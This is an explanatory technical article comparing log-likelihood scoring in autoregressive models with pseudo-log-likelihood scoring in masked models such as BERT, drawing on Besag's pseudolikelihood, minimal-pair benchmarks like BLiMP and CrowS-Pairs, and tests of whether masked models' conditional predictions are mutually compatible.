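# Are likelihood-based behavioural probes comparable across masked and autoregressive language models?

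## How the two kinds of language model score text

A language model takes some words and assigns probabilities to the words that might appear next to or between them. If a model gives one sentence a higher probability than another, researchers often take the difference as evidence about the model, for instance that it has learned a rule of grammar or absorbed a stereotype from its training text. This method is popular and takes little compute, but the results are harder to interpret when a study includes both masked and autoregressive models. Each kind produces a different sort of probability, so similar-looking scores don't have the same meaning.

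An autoregressive model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes modern language models as autoregressive "by and large". A masked model predicts hidden pieces of a text from the text on both sides. The best-known example is Google's BERT, from 2018. Much of the literature calls masked models "encoders" and autoregressive models "decoders", after two variants of the Transformer, the neural network design that both use.

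### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models read and predict text in units called tokens, each of which is a whole word or part of one. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT's case. Common words usually have their own entry, and words without one are split into fragments. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into *so*, *##uven* and *##ir*. The hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word. Vocabularies differ between models, so the same sentence may be six tokens long for one model and eight for another. For simplicity, the examples below treat every word as one token.

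At each position in a text, an autoregressive model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To score a sentence, a researcher looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, does so at every position, and multiplies the results. The justification is the chain rule of probability. The probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice everyone takes logarithms and adds. For a sentence *W* made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the log-likelihood is

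$$\log P(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

In an invented example, a model scoring the sentence "The cats annoy Tim" gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the opening word, "cats" 0.001 after "The", "annoy" 0.002 after "The cats", and "Tim" 0.0005 after "The cats annoy". The product of these probabilities is 0.00000000005, or one in twenty billion, and its natural logarithm, the sentence's log-likelihood, is about −23.7. Log-likelihoods are negative, so a score closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

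This calculation is exact, because any probability distribution over token sequences factors in this way, and any complete set of next-token predictions defines such a distribution. The model's probabilities for all possible four-token sequences, for example, sum to one. The first word has nothing before it to predict it from, so Kauf and Ivanova place a start marker in front of the sentence and leave the marker's own score out of the sum.

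### Training by filling in blanks

A left-to-right model cannot use the words after a given position to interpret it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) considered this a serious handicap for tasks such as question answering. But a developer cannot just give the model the context on both sides and keep training it to predict the next token. In a network with many layers, information about each word would leak back to its own position through neighbouring words, making the prediction trivial.

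BERT is trained to predict the original tokens at 15% of the positions in each text, chosen at random. The training procedure replaces the chosen token with a special mask marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. Devlin and colleagues included the last two options to reduce the mismatch between training and later use, because the mask marker never appears when people adapt BERT to a practical task. The 15% rate can be varied. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) hid 30% of tokens for most of the training of their own masked models and dropped to 15% only in the final phase.

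Given "The ___ annoy Tim", a model trained this way returns a probability for every token that might fill the gap. It does not return a probability for the whole sentence, and the chain rule offers no direct way to get one. For "The cats annoy Tim", the chain rule requires predicting "The" with no context and then "cats" from "The" alone, whereas BERT's training nearly always left most of the sentence visible. Kauf and Ivanova computed a left-to-right score by hiding everything to the right of each word, but they left it out of their main analysis because BERT is known to generate poor text under those conditions.

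### The pseudo-log-likelihood

The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, did most to establish it, building on earlier proposals for BERT-like models and on an idea that the statistician Julian Besag published in 1975. The recipe is to make one copy of the sentence for each token, hide a different token in each copy, note the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and add up the results:

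$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, w_{t+1}, \ldots, w_n)$$

The formula differs from the chain rule only in that it conditions each token on all the other tokens, including the later ones. For the four-word sentence, the two procedures run as follows.

| Word scored | Context in an autoregressive model | Context in a masked model |
|---|---|---|
| The | (start of text) | ___ cats annoy Tim |
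| cats | The | The ___ annoy Tim |
| annoy | The cats | The cats ___ Tim |
| Tim | The cats annoy | The cats annoy ___ |

The two models condition on the same words only in the last row, and even there the masked model has slightly more information. Its input contains exactly one blank followed by an end-of-text marker, which indicates that a single token is missing and that nothing comes after it. An autoregressive model's prediction has to cover every way "The cats annoy" could continue.

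Suppose, again with invented figures, that a masked model assigns the four hidden words probabilities of 0.4, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.002. The PLL is then about −14.7. This is much closer to zero than the autoregressive model's −23.7, but it does not show that the masked model assigns the sentence a higher probability. For every word but the last, the masked model also used the words that come after it, and the sum of the resulting log probabilities is generally not the logarithm of any sentence's probability.

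A PLL also takes more computation, because the masked model must run once for every token, while an autoregressive model produces all the terms of its sum in a single run over the sentence. Salazar and colleagues accepted the extra computation because PLLs let them use masked models "out of the box", with no further training, for jobs that had previously required an autoregressive model, such as choosing among a hundred candidate transcriptions from a speech recogniser. Kauf and Ivanova list later studies that use PLLs to examine the effects of training data, the fluency of text, knowledge of syntax and concepts, and social bias.

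### Likelihood probes and minimal pairs

Most of those studies use likelihood probes, which infer a model's tendencies from the scores it gives to chosen texts. An alternative is to have the model write something and judge the output. That requires a model that can write, which BERT was not built to do, and a person or program to do the judging. It also tends to require a model already tuned to follow instructions. A likelihood probe has none of these requirements, so it works on a model that has had only its first round of training.

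Another alternative is to train a small classifier on top of the model, for instance to label sentences as grammatical or not. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) objected in *BLiMP* that nobody could then tell how much of the classifier's success came from what the model already contained and how much from what the classifier had learned from the labelled examples. Scores taken directly from the model avoid this problem.

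A short sentence made of common words will usually get a higher probability than a long one full of rare words, regardless of which is grammatical. Warstadt and colleagues therefore used a sentence's probability as a proxy for its acceptability only when length and vocabulary were controlled. The standard way to control them is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

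"The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" form a minimal pair, and the model passes if it scores the first sentence higher. BLiMP, a test collection for English grammar, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates so that each set isolates one grammatical contrast. Some of the sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both members of a pair are equally odd, so any difference between their scores should still come from the grammar.

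Stereotype tests borrow the same design. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, paid crowd workers in the United States to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then to copy it with the fewest edits that would make it about an advantaged one. In one of the resulting pairs, somebody describes a discovery as one "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist"; in the other version the astrophysicist is male. The collection has 1,508 pairs and covers nine types of bias, among them race, religion and age. Its summary figure is a preference rate, the share of pairs in which the model scores the more stereotyping sentence higher. ("Prefers" is shorthand here for "scores higher".)

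BLiMP and CrowS-Pairs are very similar tests, but their ideal scores differ. Every BLiMP pair has a right answer, so a perfect model would score 100%. CrowS-Pairs items have no right answer, and Nangia and colleagues set the ideal at 50% because a model free of these stereotypes should favour the more stereotypical sentence no more often than the other one. A single CrowS-Pairs item is therefore very weak evidence of bias, which has to be judged from the total. Whether that total is also evidence of a model's disposition, meaning its tendency to produce a certain kind of output under stated conditions, is a separate question.

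BLiMP and CrowS-Pairs were each first used with one kind of model and later extended to the other. Warstadt and colleagues first ran BLiMP on models that predict the next word, including GPT-2, and Salazar and colleagues then scored the same pairs with PLLs from BERT and similar models. CrowS-Pairs was designed for masked models, and its creators used a variant of the PLL that sums over only the words the two sentences share. They wrote that they knew of no tractable way to estimate the equivalent quantity reliably for autoregressive models. Five years later a survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), listed CrowS-Pairs as compatible with both kinds, by "pseudo-likelihood or log-probability scoring". Comparing the two kinds of model on the same sentences therefore changes the scoring method as well as the model.

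### Four senses of "comparable"

Whether it is legitimate to compare scores across the two kinds of model depends on what one wants to compare. A good test should show real differences between models, but the scoring method might also create differences or agreements by itself. It therefore helps to imagine a masked model and an autoregressive model that have learned exactly the same facts about the language from the same text, and to ask how much their scores would have in common.

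Scores from the two kinds of model could be comparable in four senses. In the strongest sense, they share a scale, so a log-likelihood of −20 means the same as a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) of −20, and the difference between the two scores can be interpreted. In a weaker sense, both models rank any collection of sentences in the same order from most to least probable, which is all one needs to choose among candidate transcriptions. In a still weaker sense, both models score the same member of each minimal pair higher, but may rank sentences from different pairs differently. In the weakest sense, the two models have the same preference rate over many pairs.

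Each sense implies the next but not the one before it. A few more invented scores, for two BLiMP pairs, show how a weaker sense can hold when the stronger ones fail.

| Sentence | Log-likelihood (autoregressive) | PLL (masked) |
|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim | −24 | −15 |
| The cats annoys Tim | −29 | −19 |
| Many girls insulted themselves | −27 | −9 |
| Many girls insulted herself | −31 | −12 |

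Both models score the grammatical sentence higher in each pair. But their scores are on different scales, and they don't rank sentences the same way across pairs. The masked model scores the ungrammatical "Many girls insulted herself" above the grammatical "The cats annoy Tim", while the autoregressive model scores it below.

Reducing the results to preference rates can hide large differences between models on individual sentence pairs. Two models could each favour the stereotyping sentence in 60 of 100 pairs and still disagree on 80 of them, if both favoured it in 20 pairs and each alone favoured it in another 40.

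Published statistics differ in how much comparability they require. A preference rate requires only the weakest sense of comparability. Nangia and colleagues also compute a measure of confidence from the ratio of the two sentence scores in a pair. Comparing this measure between a masked model and an autoregressive model would require something close to a shared scale.

The problem is to find the strongest sense in which log-likelihoods and PLLs are comparable, and the conditions under which they are not comparable even in the weakest sense. No two real models have learned exactly the same things, but researchers can now get closer to that than they once could. Older comparisons used models that differed in size, training data and training method all at once. Weller and colleagues built pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, that share their data, architecture and nearly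 all of their training recipe. The main differences within a pair are the training objective and whether the network can use words to the right.

### Masked models in 2026

The problem still matters because masked models remain in heavy use for classifying text and for search. Weller and colleagues report that the base version of BERT was downloaded 90 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that downloads in 2026 are still concentrated in smaller, older models that companies have already built into their products. Masked models used for classification and search produce no prose to read, so probing their internal predictions is one of the few ways to look for bias in them.

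Masked models can now also generate text. A masked diffusion model is a masked model trained at every masking rate, from a few hidden tokens to all of them, so that it can start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in step by step. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) explains recent open-source diffusion models starting from simple masking. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) scales the approach up to 100 billion parameters by converting existing autoregressive models, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists a successor from September 2026.

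Google's DiffusionGemma, a discrete diffusion model, refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel. Thakoor (2026) notes in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that it can also generate one token at a time, like an autoregressive model, with only a minor loss of quality. The architecture of such a model doesn't determine which scoring method to use, so a researcher may have to choose between methods even when studying a single model.

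## What a pseudo-log-likelihood measures

A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model would write a given text, but a PLL is not. The PLL formula comes from spatial statistics, where its purpose was to estimate a model's parameters rather than to score a text.

### Besag's pseudolikelihood

Julian Besag studied data laid out in space, in which neighbouring observations tend to resemble each other. Imagine a field divided into a grid of plots, some of which contain a certain weed. A model of the field has to describe both how common the weed is and how strongly it clusters. Stoehr and Friel (2015), in *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields*, work with a model of this kind that Besag proposed in 1972. Each cell *y*ᵢ has the value +1 or −1, and the probability of a whole grid is

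$$P(y) = \frac{1}{z(\theta)} \exp\Big(\theta_0 \sum_i y_i + \theta_1 \sum_{i \sim j} y_i y_j\Big)$$

The second sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring cells. The parameter θ₀ controls how common the value +1 is, and θ₁ controls how strongly neighbours agree. The normalising constant *z*(θ) makes the probabilities of all possible grids add up to one.

The normalising constant is very hard to compute. The direct method adds up one term for every possible state of the grid, and a 16 by 16 grid has 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷. The constant also changes with the parameters, so a statistician searching for the parameters that best explain an observed field has to recompute it at every step. Faster exact methods exist, but the one Stoehr and Friel describe takes twice as long for each additional row and works only up to about 20 rows.

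Besag's way around the problem was to take the probability of each cell given all the other cells, and to multiply these probabilities together. The normalising constant then disappears, because a conditional probability is a ratio with *z*(θ) on both the top and the bottom. For a cell whose four neighbours add up to *m*,

$$P(y_i = +1 \mid \text{all other cells}) = \frac{e^{\theta_0 + \theta_1 m}}{e^{\theta_0 + \theta_1 m} + e^{-\theta_0 - \theta_1 m}}$$

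If θ₀ is 0, θ₁ is 0.5, and three of the four neighbours are +1, then *m* is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. The denominator has two terms instead of 10⁷⁷. The product of these conditional probabilities over all cells is the pseudolikelihood, and its logarithm has the same form as a PLL. Predicting one token at a time also reduces the number of terms for text, since BERT's vocabulary allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-token sequences but only 30,000 alternatives for one blank.

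### Fitting a model and scoring a text

In Besag's method, the statistician holds the data fixed and chooses the parameters that maximise the pseudolikelihood. This works because each factor is a conditional probability, so the true parameters maximise its expected logarithm. They therefore also maximise the expected sum of the logarithms, even though that sum is not itself a log-probability. *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods* (Varin, Reid and Firth, 2011) reviews the theory. Under standard regularity conditions, the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as the number of independent observations grows while the size of each stays the same. With a single observation, such as one large map, the argument holds only if distant parts of the map are nearly independent, so that they can serve as repetitions.

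Another condition is that every possible text must have a positive probability (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). Suppose a language has only two texts, "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles". Either word determines the other, so every conditional probability equals one, whether "San Francisco" makes up 99% of the texts or 1%. The pseudolikelihood is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to estimate the proportion, however much data there is. Real languages don't break the condition so completely, but fixed expressions come close. Dai and Du also warn that the method can use data inefficiently when many variables depend on one another at once.

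BERT's training resembles Besag's method. *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (Wang and Cho, 2019) describes a procedure that hides one token at random, adjusts the model to make that token more probable, and repeats this over a large collection of text. In the long run, the procedure maximises the average PLL of the training sentences. Wang and Cho acknowledge that BERT's training differs from this procedure because it hides several tokens at once.

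Consistency concerns which parameters maximise the pseudo-likelihood when there is plenty of data, but scoring sentences keeps the parameters fixed and varies the text. Consistency therefore does not imply that a sentence's PLL approximates its log-likelihood, or even that a sentence with a higher PLL is more probable. A model whose conditional probabilities are all exactly right could still produce PLLs that rank sentences differently from their true probabilities.

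### The gap between the two scores

To see what separates the scores, assume that all of a model's predictions come from one underlying distribution *P* over texts of a given length. (Real masked models may have no such distribution.) Both scores then follow from *P*. Write *w*₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before position *t* and *w*₍>ₜ₎ for the tokens after it. Subtracting the chain-rule sum from the PLL, term by term, gives

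$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) - \log P(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, w_{>t})}{P(w_t \mid w_{<t})}$$

Each term compares a token's probability with and without knowledge of the later tokens. This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the later tokens, given the earlier ones. It is positive if the later tokens make the token more probable and negative if they make it less probable. The last token contributes zero because nothing follows it.

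With only two words, *a* and *b*, the meaning of the gap is easy to see. Let *M* be their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of *P*(*a*, *b*) divided by *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). Then

$$\log P(a,b) = \log P(a) + \log P(b) + M$$

$$\mathrm{PLL}(a,b) = \log P(a) + \log P(b) + 2M$$

The PLL includes the association between *a* and *b* twice, because it uses each word to predict the other, whereas the log-likelihood includes it only once. In longer texts, the PLL can include the same dependence more than twice. For example, if a string of three binary digits always contains an even number of ones, and all four such strings are equally probable, each has a log-likelihood of −2 bits. Three independent digits would have a log-probability of −3 bits, so the dependence among the digits adds one bit. But any two digits determine the third, so the PLL is zero, which is three bits above the independent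 score because the PLL includes that one bit three times.

The average gap, over texts drawn from *P*, is known as the dual total correlation:

$$D = H(W) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(w_t \mid \text{all other tokens})$$

Here *H* is entropy, the average negative log-probability. *D* is never negative, and it is zero only if the tokens are independent of one another. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the whole text, when the other tokens always determine each token, as in the language of two city names. Every text that can occur then has a PLL of zero, so the scores give no information about which texts are common.

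PLLs are therefore higher than log-likelihoods on average, and the gap is widest in text whose words predict one another well. But a PLL is not an upper bound on the log-likelihood, because it can be lower for a particular text. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.1 but occur together with a probability of only 0.001, a tenth of what it would be if they were independent. Each word then has a probability of 0.01 given the other, so their pseudolikelihood is 0.0001, which is lower than their joint probability.

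Dai and Du also explain the difference using the chain rule, which works for any token order. In every order, the early tokens are hard to predict because most of the text is still unknown. The pseudolikelihood keeps only the last term from each order, where all the other tokens are visible, so it leaves out the hard early predictions.

### "San Francisco"

As an example, Salazar and colleagues scored "San Francisco" with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on much more text.

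| Term | GPT-2 (log-likelihood) | RoBERTa (PLL) |
|---|---|---|
| "San" | −7.749, with no context | −0.006, given "Francisco" |
| "Francisco", given "San" | −0.944 | −1.000 |
| Total | −8.693 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 and RoBERTa make only one prediction in common, "Francisco" after "San", and they give it similar probabilities, 39% and 37% respectively. Yet if both totals were log-probabilities, RoBERTa would be giving the phrase about 2,200 times the probability that GPT-2 does.

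Almost all of the difference comes from the word "San". GPT-2 gives it a probability of about 1 in 2,300 as the opening of a text, while RoBERTa gives it 99.4% when "Francisco" follows, so the two scores for "San" differ by 7.743. If the models shared one distribution, this difference would be the pointwise mutual information between the two words and would account for the entire gap between the totals. The actual gap is 7.687, which is 0.056 smaller because the models' scores for "Francisco" also differ slightly. Taken at face value, the totals suggest a large difference between two models that, on this evidence, have learned nearly the same thing about the phrase.

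### When the ranking reverses

The size of the gap varies from text to text because it depends on how strongly the words predict one another. A constant gap would do little harm, since sentences would still rank in the same order. In the following invented example, all the figures for two phrases, A and B, come from one distribution.

| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word | 0.011 | 0.1 |
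| Probability of the second word | 0.0101 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the phrase | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| First word, given the second | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Second word, given the first | 0.91 | 0.2 |
| Pseudolikelihood | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Log-likelihood | −4.61 | −3.91 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| PLL | −0.11 | −3.22 |

Phrase A is made of rare words that hardly ever occur apart, as with "San" and "Francisco", while phrase B is made of common words that combine with many others. B is twice as probable as A, but A's pseudolikelihood is more than 22 times B's.

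Even if an autoregressive model and a masked model had both learned this distribution perfectly, their standard scores would rank the phrases in opposite orders. This rules out the two strongest senses of comparability, a shared scale and a shared ranking of arbitrary sentences. Minimal pairs are a more favourable case because their two sentences share most of their words.

Rescaling doesn't restore the order. Salazar and colleagues discuss dividing each pseudolikelihood by the total for all texts of the same length, so that the values add up to one and form a proper probability distribution. But every text of that length has the same divisor, so A stays above B, and the distribution still differs from *P*.

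### Overstated certainty and its corrections

Statisticians ran into this double counting when they tried to work out how certain their estimates were. The general theory goes back to Bruce Lindsay, who in 1988 defined a composite likelihood as a weighted product of smaller likelihoods:

$$L_C(\theta; y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta; y)^{w_k}$$

A component might be the probability of one observation given all the others, which yields Besag's pseudolikelihood, or the joint probability of a pair of observations. The components overlap because the same observation appears in many of them, but multiplying them treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

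Suppose a statistician enters every observation twice. The log-likelihood doubles everywhere, so its peak stays in the same place but is twice as sharply curved. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of an estimate from this curvature, so this one would report half the true variance and a standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4.

Varin and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which uses the sensitivity *H* (not the entropy *H* above), the expected curvature of the log composite likelihood, and the variability *J*, the variance of its slope. These are equal for a genuine likelihood but generally differ for a composite one, and the correct uncertainty comes from the Godambe information, *G* = *HJ*⁻¹*H*. In the doubled-data example, *H* is two times too large and *J* is four times too large, so *G* is correct.

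The errors can be large. In *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (2009), Cooley, Davison and Ribatet simulated measurements at 20 locations and multiplied together the likelihoods of all pairs of locations, so each measurement appeared in 19 pairs. Over 500 simulated datasets, intervals that should have contained the true parameter value 95% of the time did so 16%, 21% and 37% of the time for the model's three parameters. With the full likelihood, the figures were 94% to 96%. Besag's pseudolikelihood uses conditional probabilities instead of pairwise likelihoods, but Stoehr and Friel found similar overconfidence with products of conditional probabilities for overlapping blocks of a grid.

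The two main corrections are magnitude and curvature adjustments. A magnitude adjustment multiplies the log composite likelihood by a constant, which flattens its peak. In simulations by Cooley and colleagues, this raised coverage to 89%, 92% and 100%. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) arrives at a constant of only 0.015 in one example. A curvature adjustment stretches the parameter axes around the peak by different amounts in different directions, and it brought coverage to 94%, 93% and 94%. For models of networks, *Efficient Bayesian inference for exponential random graph models by correcting the pseudo-posterior* (2015) combines a curvature adjustment with a shift of the peak and applies both to Besag's pseudolikelihood. Varin and colleagues also describe corrected likelihood-ratio tests and corrected versions of the model-selection criteria AIC and BIC.

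These corrections do not carry over to sentence scores, because they apply to inferences about parameters, and a researcher who scores sentences holds the parameters fixed. A curvature adjustment would rescale differences between parameter values, and here there are none. A magnitude adjustment would multiply the PLLs of phrases A and B by the same constant and leave them in the wrong order. The corrections also need an estimate of *J*, which requires repeated observations or a model from which to simulate them.

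Even for parameters, the adjusted function approximates the real likelihood poorly. Cooley and colleagues compared likelihood ratios from the two functions across 200 simulated datasets and found a correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.79 when each dataset contained more repetitions. They conclude that "by not having the full likelihood available, we lose information".

Sentence scores show a similar overconfidence. Suppose that two phrases have two words each, that all four words are different and have a probability of 0.1, and that the phrases have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. The first phrase is twice as probable as the second, but their pseudolikelihoods are 0.16 and 0.04, a ratio of four. For two-word phrases with equal word probabilities, the pseudolikelihood ratio is always the square of the true ratio, so odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. Halving the PLLs would fix this case, but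 not the case of phrases A and B, where the word probabilities differ. No single factor works for every text.

### The case for the PLL as a measure of fluency

Salazar and colleagues know that a PLL is not a log-probability, but argue that it is better for some purposes. They say it measures fluency, or self-consistency, meaning how well each word fits the rest of the sentence. "San Francisco" is good English, but its log-likelihood is low because "San" is an improbable first word. The gap identity supports their interpretation, since a PLL equals the log-likelihood plus a bonus for words that predict one another. For a set phrase, that bonus offsets most of the penalty for rare words.

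This could be useful in speech recognition. A recogniser produces a list of possible transcriptions and scores each one by how well it matches the audio. A language model's weighted score is then added to help choose among them. The recogniser's score already reflects which words the audio seems to contain, so the language model mainly needs to check whether the words go together. A strong preference for common words can override correct evidence from the audio. In one recording, the speaker said "clapping truth into jail". The recogniser's top-ranked transcription began "clasping truth and jail", which rescoring with GPT-2 changed to "class in truth and jail". Rescoring with an adapted BERT gave "clasping truth in jail", which is still wrong but closer.

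The overall results favour PLLs by a smaller margin than the examples suggest. On clear recordings, rescoring with the smaller GPT-2 cut the share of wrong words from 7.26% to 5.64%, and a BERT of similar size cut it to 5.41%. The larger GPT-2 and BERT cut it to 5.30% and 5.25%. GPT-2 was slightly better than the BERT of matching size at choosing among translations into English in five of six comparisons. RoBERTa did better than GPT-2 in five of six, but it had four times as much training text.

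The grammar results are stronger evidence. On BLiMP, the smaller BERT scored 84.2% and the larger GPT-2 scored 82.6%, although BERT had less than half the training data and a third of the parameters. RoBERTa scored about ten points higher than GPT-2 on some constructions that link distant parts of a sentence. PLLs did consistently worse on quantifiers such as "each" and "at most".

These comparisons all change both the model and the scoring method, so they can't show how much of the advantage comes from the PLL formula. Salazar and colleagues point to a test sentence that begins "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have". BERT predicts the verb, "have" or "has", from the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2 predicts it only from the words before it, including the misleading singular name. But GPT-2's total also includes the probabilities of the later words given the verb, so by the chain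 rule it in principle takes the whole sentence into account. If GPT-2 fails on such a sentence, the cause is an error in its learned probabilities, and BERT's success may come as much from its training as from the way its predictions are summed.

Researchers also use many likelihood probes to measure something other than fluency, such as how readily a model would produce a hostile remark about some group. An obscure insult made of words that rarely occur apart could have a PLL near zero even if it were extremely improbable under the model's underlying distribution.

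## Whether a masked model assigns one probability to a sentence

The gap between a PLL and a log-likelihood is a sum of mutual-information terms only if all of a model's predictions come from one distribution over texts. An autoregressive model always defines such a distribution through the chain rule. A masked model's predictions for different blanks may be inconsistent with one another, in which case the model has no log-likelihood for its PLL to approximate.

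### Compatible conditionals

Word-by-word predictions are compatible if a single distribution over sentences could produce them all. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives a small example of incompatible predictions. Every text has two words, and each word is either *a* or *b*. When the first word is hidden, the model gives a 99% probability that it matches the second. When the second word is hidden, the model gives *a* and *b* 50% each, whatever the first word is.

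Either rule could hold alone, but they can't both hold, because the first implies that the two words nearly always match and the second implies that they are independent. Suppose we turn "a a" into "b b" one word at a time. Changing the first word gives "b a", which is 99 times less probable, and changing the second word then makes no difference, so "b b" is 99 times less probable than "a a". If we change the second word first, we get "a b", which is as probable as "a a". Changing the first word then makes the text 99 times more probable, so "b b" is 99 times more probable than "a a". The two results differ by a factor of 9,801.

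Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain by a counting argument how such conflicts can arise. Take texts of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens. A distribution over these texts consists of |*V*|ᴸ probabilities that add up to one, so |*V*|ᴸ − 1 of them can vary freely. An autoregressive model makes one prediction for each possible beginning of a text, and each prediction contains |*V*| − 1 free numbers. The total is exactly what a distribution needs:

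$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} |V|^{t-1}(|V|-1) = |V|^L - 1$$

A masked model with one blank makes a prediction for each position and each possible context, which gives

$$L \times |V|^{L-1}(|V|-1)$$

In the two-word example, a distribution has three free numbers and the masked predictions have four. For ten-token texts and BERT's vocabulary, the masked predictions have almost ten times as many free numbers as a distribution, and predictions for texts with several blanks add more. An autoregressive model's predictions cannot be inconsistent in this way, even if the model is untrained.

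The surplus makes contradictions possible but not inevitable. McAllester (2022), in *Masked Language Modeling (MLM) Gibbs Sampling and Pseudo-Likelihood*, considers a model that can represent any set of predictions and has reached the best possible training result. Each of its masked predictions equals the true conditional probability in the population of texts, so they are all compatible. Brooks, Calef and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models*, prove a similar theorem for any model that reaches the minimum training loss. Real models do not reach that minimum. They also learn little from training about contexts that rarely occur in text, and many test sentences, such as BLiMP's "Sam ran around some glaciers", contain such contexts.

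### The Markov random field claim

BERT briefly seemed to define a probability distribution over sentences. In 2019, Wang and Cho claimed that it was a Markov random field, the family of models that includes Besag's grid model. A Markov random field gives every possible configuration a positive score, then divides that score by the sum of all the scores to get its probability. To score a sentence, Wang and Cho masked each token in turn, took BERT's raw output for the correct token before its conversion to a probability, added up these outputs and exponentiated the sum. They proposed ranking sentences of equal length by this score, without computing the total over all sentences.

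That construction does define a distribution, but Wang and Cho made a mistake in the next step. They derived the probability of one token given all the others and concluded that it equals BERT's own prediction for that token when it is masked. If that were right, BERT's predictions would necessarily be compatible.

The derivation treated the scores at the other positions as fixed while one token changed. But BERT uses each token to predict all the others, so replacing "cats" with "dogs" in "The cats annoy Tim" also changes the score of "annoy". The correct conditional probability depends on the scores at every position, and Goyal and colleagues point out that computing it for one blank would require running BERT for every word in the vocabulary. Cho withdrew the claim in a blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, crediting three colleagues at New York University with finding the error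 and taking sole responsibility for it. Cho wrote that BERT's outputs are still probabilities for one token given the rest, but there may be no joint distribution consistent with them.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) still cites the original paper as showing that masked models provide probabilities for entire sentences, although that claim has been withdrawn. The correction also weakens the link between PLLs and Besag's method. Besag multiplied conditional probabilities that all came from one model of the whole grid. BERT's predictions need not come from any model of the whole sentence, so their product may not be a pseudolikelihood.

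Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, instead describe BERT as a dependency network, a type of model that dates from 2000. A dependency network predicts each variable from all the others, and its training does not require these predictions to be consistent with one another. The dependencies are circular, since each word helps to predict the words that help to predict it, whereas in an autoregressive model they run only from earlier words to later ones.

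### The rectangle test

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, test compatibility by comparing two routes between the same two texts, as in the example with *a* and *b*. For instance, a sentence that Young and colleagues use begins "Brown cats are the most common type of pets", and the target version begins "White dogs". The first route changes "Brown" to "White" and then, with "White" in place, changes "cats" to "dogs". At each step, the word to be changed is masked, and the old word's log-probability is subtracted from the new word's. The sum of the two differences is the first route's estimate of how much more probable the new sentence is than the old one. The second route starts from the original sentence and changes "cats" before "Brown".

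The four sentences form the corners of a rectangle. Call the original *x*, the version with only the first word changed *y*, the version with only the second word changed *w*, and the version with both changed *z*. If *s* is the log-probability difference along one side, the discrepancy is

$$\delta = (s_{x \to y} + s_{y \to z}) - (s_{x \to w} + s_{w \to z})$$

If the predictions all come from one distribution π, each side equals the difference between two values of log π. Both routes then add up to log π(*z*) − log π(*x*), so δ is zero. A single rectangle with a nonzero δ therefore proves that the predictions are incompatible.

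Sana and colleagues sampled 300 rectangles per model from MS MARCO, a collection of passages used in search research. They drew the replacement tokens from each model's own 50 most probable predictions, which kept the altered texts plausible under that model. The last column below gives the mean size of δ, a natural logarithm, converted to a ratio of probabilities.

| Model | Parameters | Mean size of δ | As a ratio |
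|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.644 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 0.798 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.735 | 2.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | 150 million | 0.753 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0 | 1 |

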